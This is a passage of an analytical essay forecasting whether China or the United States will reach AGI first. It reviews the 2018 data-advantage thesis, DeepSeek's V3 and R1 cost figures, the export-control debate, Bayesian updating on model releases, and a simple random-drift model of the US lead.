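If China also speeds up, it stays six months behind, but the capability gap doubles. If it doesn't, the gap triples and China needs three times as long to reach the current American level. The usual measure of lag, how long ago the United States was at China's current level, rises by only half in that case, so a forecaster who tracks only that measure could miss most of the change.

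### How China could overtake

Before about 2029, China seems more likely to fall further behind the United States than to overtake it. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production. However, it did not rule out laboratories with less computing power competing at the frontier, especially after another breakthrough like reasoning models.

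The most direct way for China to overtake the United States is to discover a method that needs much less computing power. Chinese laboratories have a strong reason to look for one, and a failed experiment costs less on a small training run than on a huge one. But American laboratories could copy the method and apply it with ten times the chips. China would then reach AGI first only if the method led there within a few months or its inventors kept it secret. If a leading Chinese laboratory stopped publishing its research and weights, forecasters would therefore have a reason to raise their estimate of China's chances, although the laboratory might only be trying to make more money.

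China could also catch up if progress stalled. Suppose American models reached a ceiling in January and Chinese models reached the same one in August. If the ceiling was above AGI, the United States would already have reached AGI first. If it was below AGI, the countries would be level, and the winner would depend on who found the next important idea. America's record of major breakthroughs would still give it an advantage, but a smaller one than its current lead in models does.

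China could also take the lead by pooling its scattered chips. The AI Futures Project imagines a single Chinese project with 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, competing with an American company that has 15 to 20 percent. If effective computing power grows 13-fold a year, that 1.5- to twofold disadvantage amounts to a lag of only two to three months, so a slightly better method could put China ahead. In November 2026, however, Moonshot and Z.ai were still developing separate models and looking for their own chips and data.

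American laboratories might pause development for longer than their lead, and Chinese laboratories could then pass them. But the Chinese laboratories would probably progress more slowly than they do now, because they would have fewer new American models to copy.

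## The forecast that China's data would give it the lead

In the late 2010s, many investors, journalists and officials thought China could overtake the United States in AI because it had a data advantage that the United States couldn't copy. AI systems learn from examples, and China's huge population produced them through everyday activities such as paying for lunch with a phone.

### The argument in 2018

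The best-known version of this forecast appears in *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who now invests in Chinese start-ups. According to a review in Fortune (2018), Lee argued that AI had moved from an "age of discovery", which rewards brilliant researchers, to an "age of implementation", in which engineers need only be competent and access to data matters most. Gao and Wu (2018) report in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* that he called data China's most significant edge in AI.

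Lee predicted that China's sophistication in business AI could overtake America's in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*.

The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers have already found the important methods, so progress now depends mainly on data.
2. China has more data, because of its population, its mobile payments and its weak privacy rules.
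3. This data is useful for the AI systems that matter most, and American companies can't get an equivalent.

If all three are true, China should take the lead. The third is easy to overlook when data is compared to oil. Almost any buyer can use a barrel of oil, but a record of a taxi ride is not useful to every AI system.

The press had been making the same case since 2017. The Economist's *Why China’s AI push is worrying* (2017) listed abundant data among the ideal conditions for developing AI, and said China met those conditions better than America in some respects. The Verge quoted an analyst who called China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 "very realistic". GZERO Media (2017) reported that China had three times as many mobile phone users as the United States, ordered ten times as much food online and made 50 times as many mobile payments, and asked whether China's advantage would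 be insurmountable. Those figures came from a paper that Lee's investment firm co-wrote with the consultancy Eurasia Group, so they were not independent support for his book.

Chinese officials made similar claims. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences expected China to hold 20 percent of the world's data by 2020. That is only slightly more than China's share of the world's population.

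### How much data would have to matter

Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, tested the first premise by estimating each country's share of the world's AI capability in four areas.

| Percent of world total | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Average** | **17** | **33** |

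China led only in data. For the two countries to draw level, China's lead in data, multiplied by some weight, would have to equal America's combined lead in the other three areas:

weight × (20.0 − 5.5) = 40.4 + 20.5 + 15.2.

The weight is 5.2, so data would have to matter about five times as much as each of the other areas and make up 64 percent of the total. (Ding gives the weight as "over four".)

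A year later, Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019), in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, scored the United States at 44.2 points out of 100, China at 32.3 and the European Union at 23.5. They too gave data a quarter of the weight, and China led the United States in that category by 11.6 points to 8.1. Data would need about 60 percent of the weight for China to tie the United States overall.

These calculations show that for Lee and Qi Lu's thesis to hold, data had to be more than the most important of several inputs. They do not refute the thesis, since Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, believed that data was the ultimate driver of AI and would have accepted giving it a high weight.

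### Whether China really had more

Ding used each country's number of mobile phone users as a proxy for its data, because he couldn't find comparable figures for data. This measure leaves out the foreign customers of American companies. Matt Sheehan, in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), pointed out that WeChat had 1.1 billion users, mostly in China, while Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide. If Ding had compared those two apps instead, the United States would have led in all four areas, and China would have stayed behind however much weight he gave to data.

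Sheehan also argued that quantity is only one of five dimensions of data:

| Dimension | Who led in 2019 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Neither clearly | Chinese companies gained users faster at home, but American ones could reach more people |
| Depth | China | Phones recorded meals, bicycle trips and appointments as well as online habits |
| Quality | United States | Records were more accurate, and more of them were in consistent digital formats |
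| Diversity | United States | Users came from many countries and spoke many languages |
| Access | China | Companies could use footage from cameras in public places |

He described his assessments as relatively subjective. Some of China's advantages were also smaller than they looked. Many surveillance cameras had no AI, for instance, and cities often couldn't combine the footage in larger systems.

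Castro and colleagues also found that each country led on some measures. About 525 million people in China used mobile payments, compared with 55 million in the United States, and this measure accounted for 2.2 points of China's 3.5-point lead in data. But American organisations generated more data in their work, at 966 million terabytes to China's 684 million. Adjusting for population and workforce gave the United States the lead in data, by 11.0 points to 7.9. The unadjusted totals are more relevant to a race between countries, though, because a model learns from all the examples a developer has, however many people produced them.

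The critics disagreed about China's privacy rules. Ding doubted that they would stay lax, because in January 2018 the government had issued a standard on personal information that one analyst considered more onerous than Europe's data protection law. Castro and colleagues still ranked China as having the lowest regulatory barriers in 2019.

Lee's claim about implementation had some support. In 2018, 32 percent of Chinese firms were adopting AI, compared with 22 percent of American ones. However, Ding later argued in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China was poor at spreading new technology through its economy, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies.

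### Why the thesis faded

Large language models undermined the first and third premises. They learn mainly by predicting the next word in text such as books, web pages and computer code. Much of this text is in English, and developers in both countries can collect a large part of it from the open web. Records of payments and bicycle trips do little to improve a model's ability in mathematics or programming. Ding told McKinsey Global Institute that data is "always application-specific", and that having the most phone users doesn't help a country build self-driving cars.

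Language models also made compute the scarce input. As a rule of thumb,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of text.

Developers usually increase model size and the amount of text together, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as much compute. If China had 3.6 times as much useful text as the United States (the ratio between Ding's two data shares), Chinese developers would need 13 times as much compute as American ones to make full use of it, but they have far less.

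The two indexes also have this weakness. Both add up scores, so extra data can offset missing chips. But a laboratory that is short of chips gains little from more text, because training uses the two inputs together.

The critics partly anticipated the change. Ding credited Helen Toner with the point that future systems might need less ready-made data because, for example, robots could train in simulations. Sheehan wrote that methods like those behind AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, could make chips and researchers more valuable than user data. However, public text displaced consumer data before simulation did.

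Lee's two-year forecast period ended in 2020, and China did not lead in the most capable models. However, he was talking about business applications and did not specify what would count as China overtaking the United States. The idea of a data advantage persisted after that. In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *National Data Action Plan* urged the United States to treat its data with the same urgency as its industrial policy. More recent analyses often leave data out. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* names compute and talent as the two prerequisites for repeated breakthroughs.

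### Facial recognition

The thesis was right about at least one kind of AI, facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that worked for the police and other public-security agencies. This work often gives a company access to surveillance video, which it can use to train its algorithms. It can then use the same data or algorithms in commercial products, such as software that tracks shoppers.

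The economists identified 7,837 facial-recognition companies and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local area had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person. They then measured how much each company's output changed after its first public-security contract, and compared companies whose first contract was data-rich with those whose first contract was data-scarce. Because both groups had government contracts, the comparison helps separate the effect of data from that of money or political connections.

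Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2 percent on their earlier output. Their government software output rose by 51.9 percent. Companies with data-rich contracts tended to be older and better funded, but the two groups had shown similar trends before the contracts.

*Has Access to Government Data Given China's AI Firms an Innovation Edge*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, concludes that government data helped Chinese companies become world leaders in commercial facial recognition. The study counts software products, an imperfect measure of their quality, and compares Chinese companies only with one another. But it is good evidence that a lack of data can limit progress.

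All three premises held in this case. The basic method was known, accurate systems needed enormous numbers of faces, and the Chinese state had footage that a foreign competitor couldn't buy. A forecaster can test any claim that a country's resources will decide the race by asking the same things:

- Under the method that will produce AGI, is this the scarce input, so that having more of it would improve models more than having more of anything else?
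- Does the country have more of the kind that the method can use?
- Are its rivals unable to buy, copy or generate a substitute?

### Factories, users and training environments

*Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* (Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, 2025) reports that China was the first country to create official data markets and that companies there can count data as an asset on their balance sheets. These policies could improve access to data, but they don't make data the input that limits AI development. In *Chasing Artificial General Intelligence*, Tao sees great potential in China's data but lists chips as the country's most pressing vulnerability.

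The argument is strongest for robots, where data may well be scarce. The web has plenty of text about how to assemble a machine but few recordings of the forces and movements involved. China leads in industrial robots, and CCPIT, a Chinese trade body, cites a count of more than 35,000 basic-level smart factories and 8,200 advanced ones. China was already ahead in data from connected devices in 2018, with 152 million terabytes to America's 69 million.

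But much of this data may be the wrong kind. A general-purpose robot would learn little more from a million repetitions of one welding movement than from the first. Companies would also have to record the data in compatible formats and share it. Simulations could replace part of it, and robot data matters mainly if AGI is defined to include physical work.

User feedback is a weaker advantage by that test. China had about 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than twice as many as six months earlier, according to Taipei Times (2025). Their conversations can show a developer which answers people prefer and where a model fails. But an ordinary user often can't tell whether a difficult proof or a long program is correct. American companies also collect feedback from users around the world. Chinese laboratories are finding more customers abroad, as Asia Society reports, which could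 make their feedback more varied, but they get no feedback from people who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.

Training environments for AI agents are the form of data closest to how laboratories now improve their best models. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an online shop or a program with a known bug. Laboratories use environments for reinforcement learning, with software checking each result. Each attempt by a model produces new data, so a laboratory with more compute can generate more data.

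China has many skilled programmers, who can build training environments for less than American programmers would charge. Its large population of consumers doesn't help with this work. The programmers could give China a real advantage if good tasks turn out to be harder to get than chips. At present, American laboratories can pay for environments more easily than Chinese laboratories can get the chips to use them.

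### How sure to be of the method

Lee could have been right about how much data China had and still have made a bad forecast, because he was too sure of the method. Suppose a forecaster in 2018 thought there was a 40 percent chance that the most important AI systems would depend on consumer data. She gave China a 70 percent chance of leading in that case and a 20 percent chance otherwise. Her overall forecast should have been

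0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40 percent.

If she had treated the method as certain, she would have said 70 percent. The numbers are invented, but most of the error comes from leaving out the second term.

Like the argument about China's data, the argument that America's chips will give it the lead assumes that an advantage in one input will decide the race. The evidence for the chip argument is better, because models have kept improving with compute across several changes of method, from larger training runs to reasoning and agents. But a forecaster who gives the United States a 90 percent chance if AGI needs enormous amounts of compute should also estimate how likely AGI is to need that much, and what the country's chance would be if it doesn't.

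Data would deserve more weight again if larger training runs produced better models only when developers also had new kinds of data. The same would be true if a Chinese laboratory pulled ahead in general-purpose robots because it had factory recordings that American companies couldn't obtain or simulate.

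## How DeepSeek's releases changed the estimates

In the winter of 2024–25, DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few chips, released models that came close to the best American ones. These releases therefore became the main test of the argument that America's advantage in chips will decide the race.

Earlier estimates of China's lag varied widely. In July 2024, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told the journalist Lily Yu that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years. Washington restricted chip exports expecting this to slow China down, but its policy didn't imply a specific lag. Epoch AI later measured an average lag of seven months since 2023.

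Forecasters who followed China closely had less reason to be surprised than investors did. Metaculus had asked whether China would have a frontier laboratory before 2026, and a saved copy of the page shows that the question had resolved to "yes" by 22 December 2024, four days before DeepSeek released V3 and a month before R1. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd had thought it unlikely that a Chinese model would soon reach the top three on Chatbot Arena, as R1 did in January.

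### What the $5.6 million figure covered

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, having made it by training V3 further in reasoning, an approach OpenAI had used for o1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, based on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate the cost of R1's additional training at the same rent.

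| Training | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3, extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero | 147,000 | $0.29 million |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5.87 million** |

By this method, both models together cost under $6 million. The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million. The paper concluded that DeepSeek's model still followed the known relationship between computing power and model size.

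The misunderstanding was about what V3's cost figure included. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and test runs. It covers renting the chips for the hours used, but not buying them or paying salaries. It also doesn't appear to include the training of an earlier model in the R1 series, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

The size of the omission is easier to see in a more open project. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the training of a much smaller model, reports trials of four settings for one tuning stage, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Those trials took about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times as many as DeepSeek reported for all of V3's final tuning.

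DeepSeek's total stock of chips is still in dispute. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited a SemiAnalysis report that the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips. He put their cost at around $1 billion, about 180 times the headline figure. ChinaTalk's introduction to Yu's interview gives a similar number, but it comes from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, so it is not an independent estimate.

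Minutes of a 2026 investor meeting suggest a smaller stock. Zhang Yushuo's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that, according to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. The H20 may explain part of the difference, because it counts as one Hopper chip but has about a sixth of the computing speed of an H200. But if most of the hardware arrived in mid-2026, the estimate of 50,000 chips for January 2025 looks too high. Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed the minutes.

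### Investors, experts and crowds

Investors ignored V3's cost for a month, but about a week after R1 appeared, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, almost $600 billion, in what 80,000 Hours calls the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent in a day, according to Hindustan Times. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment".

The cost estimate had been public since December, so the delay before Nvidia's price fell suggests that investors were reacting to attention as well as to new information. Amodei considered V3 more innovative than R1, and suspected that R1 became famous partly because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 hid. The fall in Nvidia's price is also poor evidence about who will reach AGI first, because it reflects what investors expected companies to spend on chips. The American cloud companies' budgets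 for 2026 show that investors were wrong to fear lower spending.

Experts' stated leads moved by very different amounts.

| Source | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by Chow | Three years or more (2022) | Months |
| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | Two to three years | Two to three months |
| Liang Wenfeng | "One or two years" (July 2024) | 12 to 18 months (July 2026, unconfirmed) |
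| Dario Amodei | – | V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older |

Zhang gave both figures to China Daily after the event, which may have exaggerated the change. Liang's estimate hardly moved in two years, although he knows DeepSeek's work better than any of the others. He was speaking to investors whose money would buy computing power, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But he doesn't seem to have wanted the remarks published. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because he was frustrated that his remarks had spread online.

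No forecasts of which country will reach AGI first seem to survive from both before and after R1's release on Metaculus, Manifold or Polymarket, so nobody can say how much R1 changed the crowd's forecast. The closest substitute is Metaculus's question about laboratories, which has known figures only from 2025 and June 2026. The upper bound on China's chances fell between those dates, even though Chinese laboratories kept releasing strong models.

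### Did the export controls fail?

Two opposite interpretations of the releases appeared within days. One, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because scarce chips forced Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. If that was right, America's advantage in computing power would matter less with each new method.

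Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success was compatible with effective export controls. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also perhaps half as advanced, measured by training cost, as American models from a year earlier, so he considered it normal for V3 to cost about eight times less than they had. He expected American laboratories to adopt the same savings and spend them on larger models. Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls, but even though it did not help his case, he called V3's engineering "genuine and impressive".

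In the 2024 interview, before DeepSeek's success, Liang said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed twice the computing power because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. At Amodei's rate of a fourfold fall in cost each year, this fourfold handicap equals one year, the lower end of the gap Liang mentioned.

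R1's release alone could not settle the argument over export controls, because DeepSeek could have trained both V3 and R1 on H800s it bought legally before the rules tightened in October 2023, only 15 months before R1 came out.

V4 was a better test. DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April 2026, 15 months after R1 (DeepSeek, *DeepSeek V4 Preview Release*, 2026). In between, it had updated its older models several times and reportedly lost time on the failed training run with Huawei chips. DeepSeek planned to launch the finished version in mid-July (TechNode, *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing*, 2026), but V4-Pro stayed in preview until 13 August.

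CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw the results. V4 was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science. However, it solved 46 percent of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with GPT-5.5's 79 percent, and scored 44 percent on a private programming test, compared with 78 percent. V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable small American model on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive across the seven.

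This record supports Amodei's reading more than Brookings'. DeepSeek remained efficient but did not keep up with American companies that had more chips. Amodei had also predicted that it would soon become harder for several companies to produce equally good reasoning models, because training them was cheap only at first. Chinese developers then needed more than nine months to match OpenAI's o3.

However, they have needed less time for most later models, so the squeeze he expected has been only partial. His essay also argued that much depended on whether China could get "millions of chips" by 2026 or 2027. By ChinaTalk's estimates, China as a whole meets that threshold, but no single Chinese laboratory is known to come close.

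A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum copy of the essay, raised a different objection. Amodei treated R1 as essentially a copy of o1, but the team behind the ARC puzzles considered R1-Zero more important. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason by trial and error, without first showing it worked examples. This is evidence of Chinese originality, although it doesn't show that chips matter less.

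Brookings' argument could still prove right over a longer period. Huawei said that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of V4's training, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model as China pushes for tech autonomy* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly plans to start the main training of its next leading model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT at the end of 2026. That date looks optimistic, as Huawei had still not delivered the chip in late November. In *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, Dolphin Research expects the difficulty to be connecting more than 10,000 chips and recovering from failures. It does not expect the outcome to be fully clear before 2028.

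### Reactions to later releases

None of the major Chinese releases of 2026 is known to have shaken American markets as much as R1 did.

| Release | Share prices | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 preview, 24 April | Nvidia rose. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC gained 10 percent; Zhipu and MiniMax each lost 9 percent | Analysts called the announcement predictable |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.2, 13 June | Little response in the United States | Musk expected China to match the frontier by early 2027 |
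| Moonshot's Kimi K3, 16 July | A "sharp" reaction, with no figure given | First place on a coding leaderboard; analysts spoke of a lead of "weeks" |

After DeepSeek released V4, shares in its Chinese rivals fell, while Nvidia's rose on good results from Intel. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told Reuters that valuations already reflected the expectation of new competitors (Deccan Herald, *AI Model Release*). Hindustan Times says markets stayed calm after GLM-5.2's release partly because it is hard to judge how good Chinese models are.

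*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes the reaction to K3. According to NDTV, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions less than two days after the launch because demand had nearly exhausted its computing capacity. The company could not serve everyone who wanted to use K3, although coverage of the ranking made the model look like proof that China had overcome its chip shortage.

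Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap between American and Chinese models that averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026. The gap fell to 9 percent in May, 6 percent in June and about 3 percent by early October. The drop to 3 percent followed the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a small, cheap model. Dolphin Research said the model's October update improved cost and coding, but compared it with lightweight American models rather than the strongest ones. The measured gap can therefore be at a record low while Chinese models remain well behind the strongest American ones.

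In mid-September, *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) described China as rapidly closing the American lead. By 27 November, Ahmed was writing of a "floundering frontier" and a lag that might grow to nine months. New limits on rented chips, stronger defences against distillation, better American models and a revised index all contributed to the change in tone. The chip limits and distillation defences are reasons to change a forecast of the future lag, but the revised index changes only the measurement.

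Not everyone was pessimistic. A day later, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasted America's three leading labs with China's "rotating cast of dozens". Qian thinks many people in Washington are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek's releases, even though evaluations have kept showing that China is behind.

### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how much R1 should have changed an estimate of the lag. Suppose that in December 2024 a forecaster considered two possibilities: a 40 percent chance that China's typical lag was four months, and a 60 percent chance that it was 12. Her expected lag was

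0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.8 months.

R1 then roughly matched o1 on reasoning tasks about four months after OpenAI had released a preview of o1. She has to ask how likely a release like that was in each case. With a typical lag of four months, she might say 60 percent. With a lag of 12 months she might say 20 percent, because the time to match a model varies and reasoning was a new technique that was still cheap to copy. The release was three times as likely under the shorter lag, so

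new odds = (40 ÷ 60) × (60 ÷ 20) = 2 to 1.

R1 raises her probability of a four-month lag to 67 percent and lowers her expected lag to 6.7 months. Although R1 was strong evidence, it moves her estimate by only about two months, while Zhang Yaqin's estimate moved by around two years.

The inputs are judgements, and the ratio between the two likelihoods matters most.

| How much likelier R1 was under the shorter lag | Chance of a four-month lag | Expected lag |
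|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 50 percent | 8.0 months |
| 3 times | 67 percent | 6.7 months |
| 10 times | 87 percent | 5.0 months |

With only these two possibilities, the estimate can never fall below four months. To test the claim that China had caught up, she could give parity a 5 percent starting chance and reduce the other two possibilities to 38 and 57 percent. If a release like R1 was 90 percent likely under parity, the chance of parity rises to about 12 percent, which is more than double the starting chance but still low.

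Headlines encourage a larger update partly because they report the most impressive release from a large field. Suppose ten Chinese developers each have a 10 percent chance, in a given year, of releasing a model that makes the lag look much shorter than it is. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

A surprise from somewhere in China is therefore much weaker evidence than a surprise from a company the forecaster had picked in advance. This correction matters more because China has many laboratories, as Gul points out. Their number is also a reason to think China will keep producing strong models even if one company fails.

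In January 2025, people also counted the same event several times by treating the cost figure, R1's test scores, the fall in Nvidia's share price and Andreessen's comment as four separate pieces of evidence. The share price fall and the comment were reactions to the models. The low cost was roughly what the existing trend predicted, so it should have changed the estimate only slightly.

Forecasters should also update on disappointing results, which attract less attention. Suppose the forecaster thinks that V4's long delay and eight-month lag were 20 percent likely if China typically trails by four months, and 40 percent likely if it trails by 12. Her odds in favor of the four-month lag would fall from 2:1 back to even, and her expected lag would rise to eight months, reversing more than half of the change that R1 caused. The likelihood ratio is only two because V4 came from a single laboratory,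 and other Chinese companies had caught up with DeepSeek by then.

A forecaster can guard against overreacting to the next headline by writing down her likelihoods before the release. For DeepSeek's planned Ascend model, she could estimate, for each lag she considers possible, the chance that the model appears by the end of 2027 and scores within six months of the best American model on CAISI's tests. If the deadline passes without such a model, she should update on that too.

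## Combining the evidence into a probability and a lead size

Today's seven-month lag could change before AGI arrives, so a forecaster also has to estimate how much it might change. The simple model below illustrates one way to do this. It is not a published estimate, and readers can recalculate it with different inputs if they disagree with any of these.

### A lead that drifts at random

Suppose the United States leads by seven months in December 2026, and the lead then drifts at random, as likely to grow as to shrink. After one year the standard deviation is five months, which means about a two-thirds chance that the lead is between two and 12 months. Random changes partly cancel out, so the spread grows with the square root of time:

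spread after t years = 5 × √t months.

If AGI arrives in two years, the standard deviation of the change in the lead is 5 × 1.41, or 7.1 months. China is first if the United States' seven-month lead falls below zero. That is a fall of more than 0.99 standard deviations (7 ÷ 7.1), which has a 16 percent chance under a normal distribution. The United States is first by more than a year if its lead grows by more than five months, or 0.71 standard deviations, which has a 24 percent chance. In the remaining 60 percent of cases, the United States is first by less than a year.

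If AGI takes ten years, the standard deviation is 15.8 months and China has a 33 percent chance of getting there first. If the standard deviation after one year is three months rather than five, China's chance is 5 percent if AGI takes two years and 23 percent if it takes ten.

### What each assumption does

The starting lead comes from Epoch AI's average since 2023, which is close to the best estimate for late November 2026. Other measures give very different gaps. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from a research programme on AI safety, compared 447 models and found a gap of 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the method. It also found that developers' own figures were about five percentage points too high, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. Exaggeration by developers is therefore a weak reason to increase the estimate of China's lag.

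Uncertainty about today's lead has little effect on the probability. If the seven-month estimate could easily be off by two months in either direction, China's chance at two years rises only from 16 to 17 percent, because the drift in the lead is much larger than that error.

Five months is a generous figure for the drift. A quantity that drifts at random covers an average range of about 1.6 × yearly spread × √years. Epoch AI's measured lag ranged from four to 14 months over three years, so

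yearly spread ≈ 10 ÷ (1.6 × √3) ≈ 3.6 months.

Even this may be too high, because the lag jumps whenever a laboratory releases a model. The argument for five is that the next few years could be less stable than the last three, with new limits on rented chips and AI systems doing more of the research.

The model also includes no trend in the gap, because the evidence conflicts on whether it is widening or narrowing. CAISI found in May 2026 that the gap was still widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, but AISI's cyber-security results, reported by NDTV, showed it narrowing. Trends for individual laboratories are also mixed. scaling01 calculates that Z.ai gains 16.2 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, faster than OpenAI at 14.3 but slower than Anthropic at 18.1 or more.

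The model's most doubtful assumption may be symmetry, which treats going from seven months behind to level as no harder than going from level to seven months ahead. A country that has drawn level has nobody left to copy. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares China's position to that of Soviet engineers whose superiors told them to copy American chips exactly, which kept them permanently in second place. It also quotes a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. One way to model this is to stop the spread growing beyond six months, as if something pulled the lead back towards seven.

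The table changes one assumption at a time. All figures are percentages.

| Assumption | China first, AGI in 2 years | US first by over a year | China first, AGI in 10 years | US first by over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month lead, yearly spread of five | 16 | 24 | 33 | 38 |
| Yearly spread of three months | 5 | 12 | 23 | 30 |
| Starting lead of three months | 34 | 10 | 42 | 28 |
| Starting lead of ten months | 8 | 39 | 26 | 45 |
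| China gains one month a year | 24 | 16 | 58 | 17 |
| Spread stops growing at six months | 12 | 20 | 12 | 20 |

The three-month lead roughly matches scaling01's trend lines on Artificial Analysis's index. If China steadily gains one month a year, its chance of being first rises only modestly by 2028, but it becomes the favourite by 2036. Without such a gain, China's chance can approach 50 percent but never exceed it. Anyone who thinks China is more likely than not to be first therefore needs a reason beyond general uncertainty to expect it to overtake the United States.

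### Adjustments

The model leaves out several developments that would change the lead in a known direction. The effect sizes below are judgements, based where possible on the earlier estimates for chips and copying.

American laboratories hold some models back before releasing them. To account for this, ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead, citing evidence that Chinese laboratories rush their models out, and scaling01 adds one month. The table uses one month because little is known about how long Chinese laboratories hold their models.

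**Chip limits.** Losing all the computing power it rents abroad would set China back two to three months. Some loopholes will survive, but China's stocks of foreign memory are also running out, so two months is a reasonable estimate of the setback if AGI comes in two years. If AGI comes in ten years, today's rules will matter little.

**Limits on copying.** Ending distillation completely might delay China by two to five months. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. But customers can still see the actions a model takes when it writes and tests code, and Chinese laboratories can train on those. With a one-in-three chance that the defences last, the expected delay is about one month.

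**Chinese chip production.** If China's deficit in computing power fell from 16-fold to fivefold by 2036, and effective computing power grew 13-fold a year, the lead would shrink by

12 × log(16 ÷ 5) ÷ log(13) ≈ 5 months.

**AI-accelerated research.** In the earlier example, one year in which only American research doubled its pace added three months to the usual measure of China's lag. A two-in-three chance of such a year before AGI therefore adds two months on average. If AGI takes ten years, China will probably have more chips to run its own AI researchers, so the table adds only one month.

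**An American pause.** By the same formula, halving the computing power of American laboratories for long enough to take full effect would delay them by about three months. A one-in-three chance of a restriction that severe therefore shortens the expected lead by about one month.

If China stole an American model's weights, it would still need about three months to train a successor. Theft could therefore cut a seven-month lead to three months, and a one-in-four chance of that shortens the expected lead by one month.

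There is perhaps a 5 percent chance that a secret Chinese project is already level with the best American laboratory. In that case, each country would have an even chance of reaching AGI first.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a new approach to AI makes existing leads irrelevant, and that China then has a 35 percent chance of reaching AGI first. China's chance is below 50 percent because American laboratories have more chips and a better record of major breakthroughs, and could copy a Chinese discovery.

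The next table adds the adjustments in order, so each percentage includes all the rows above it.

| Adjustment | Effect on US lead, AGI in 2 years | China first | Effect on US lead, AGI in 10 years | China first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 months | 16% | 7 months | 33% |
| American models held back | +1 | 13% | +1 | 31% |
| Chip limits | +2 | 8% | 0 | 31% |
| Limits on copying | +1 | 6% | 0 | 31% |
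| Chinese chip production | 0 | 6% | −5 | 42% |
| AI-accelerated research | +2 | 3% | +1 | 40% |
| American pause | −1 | 4% | −1 | 42% |
| Theft | −1 | 6% | −1 | 45% |
| Unreleased Chinese system | 5% chance of a level race | 8% | 5% chance of a level race | 45% |
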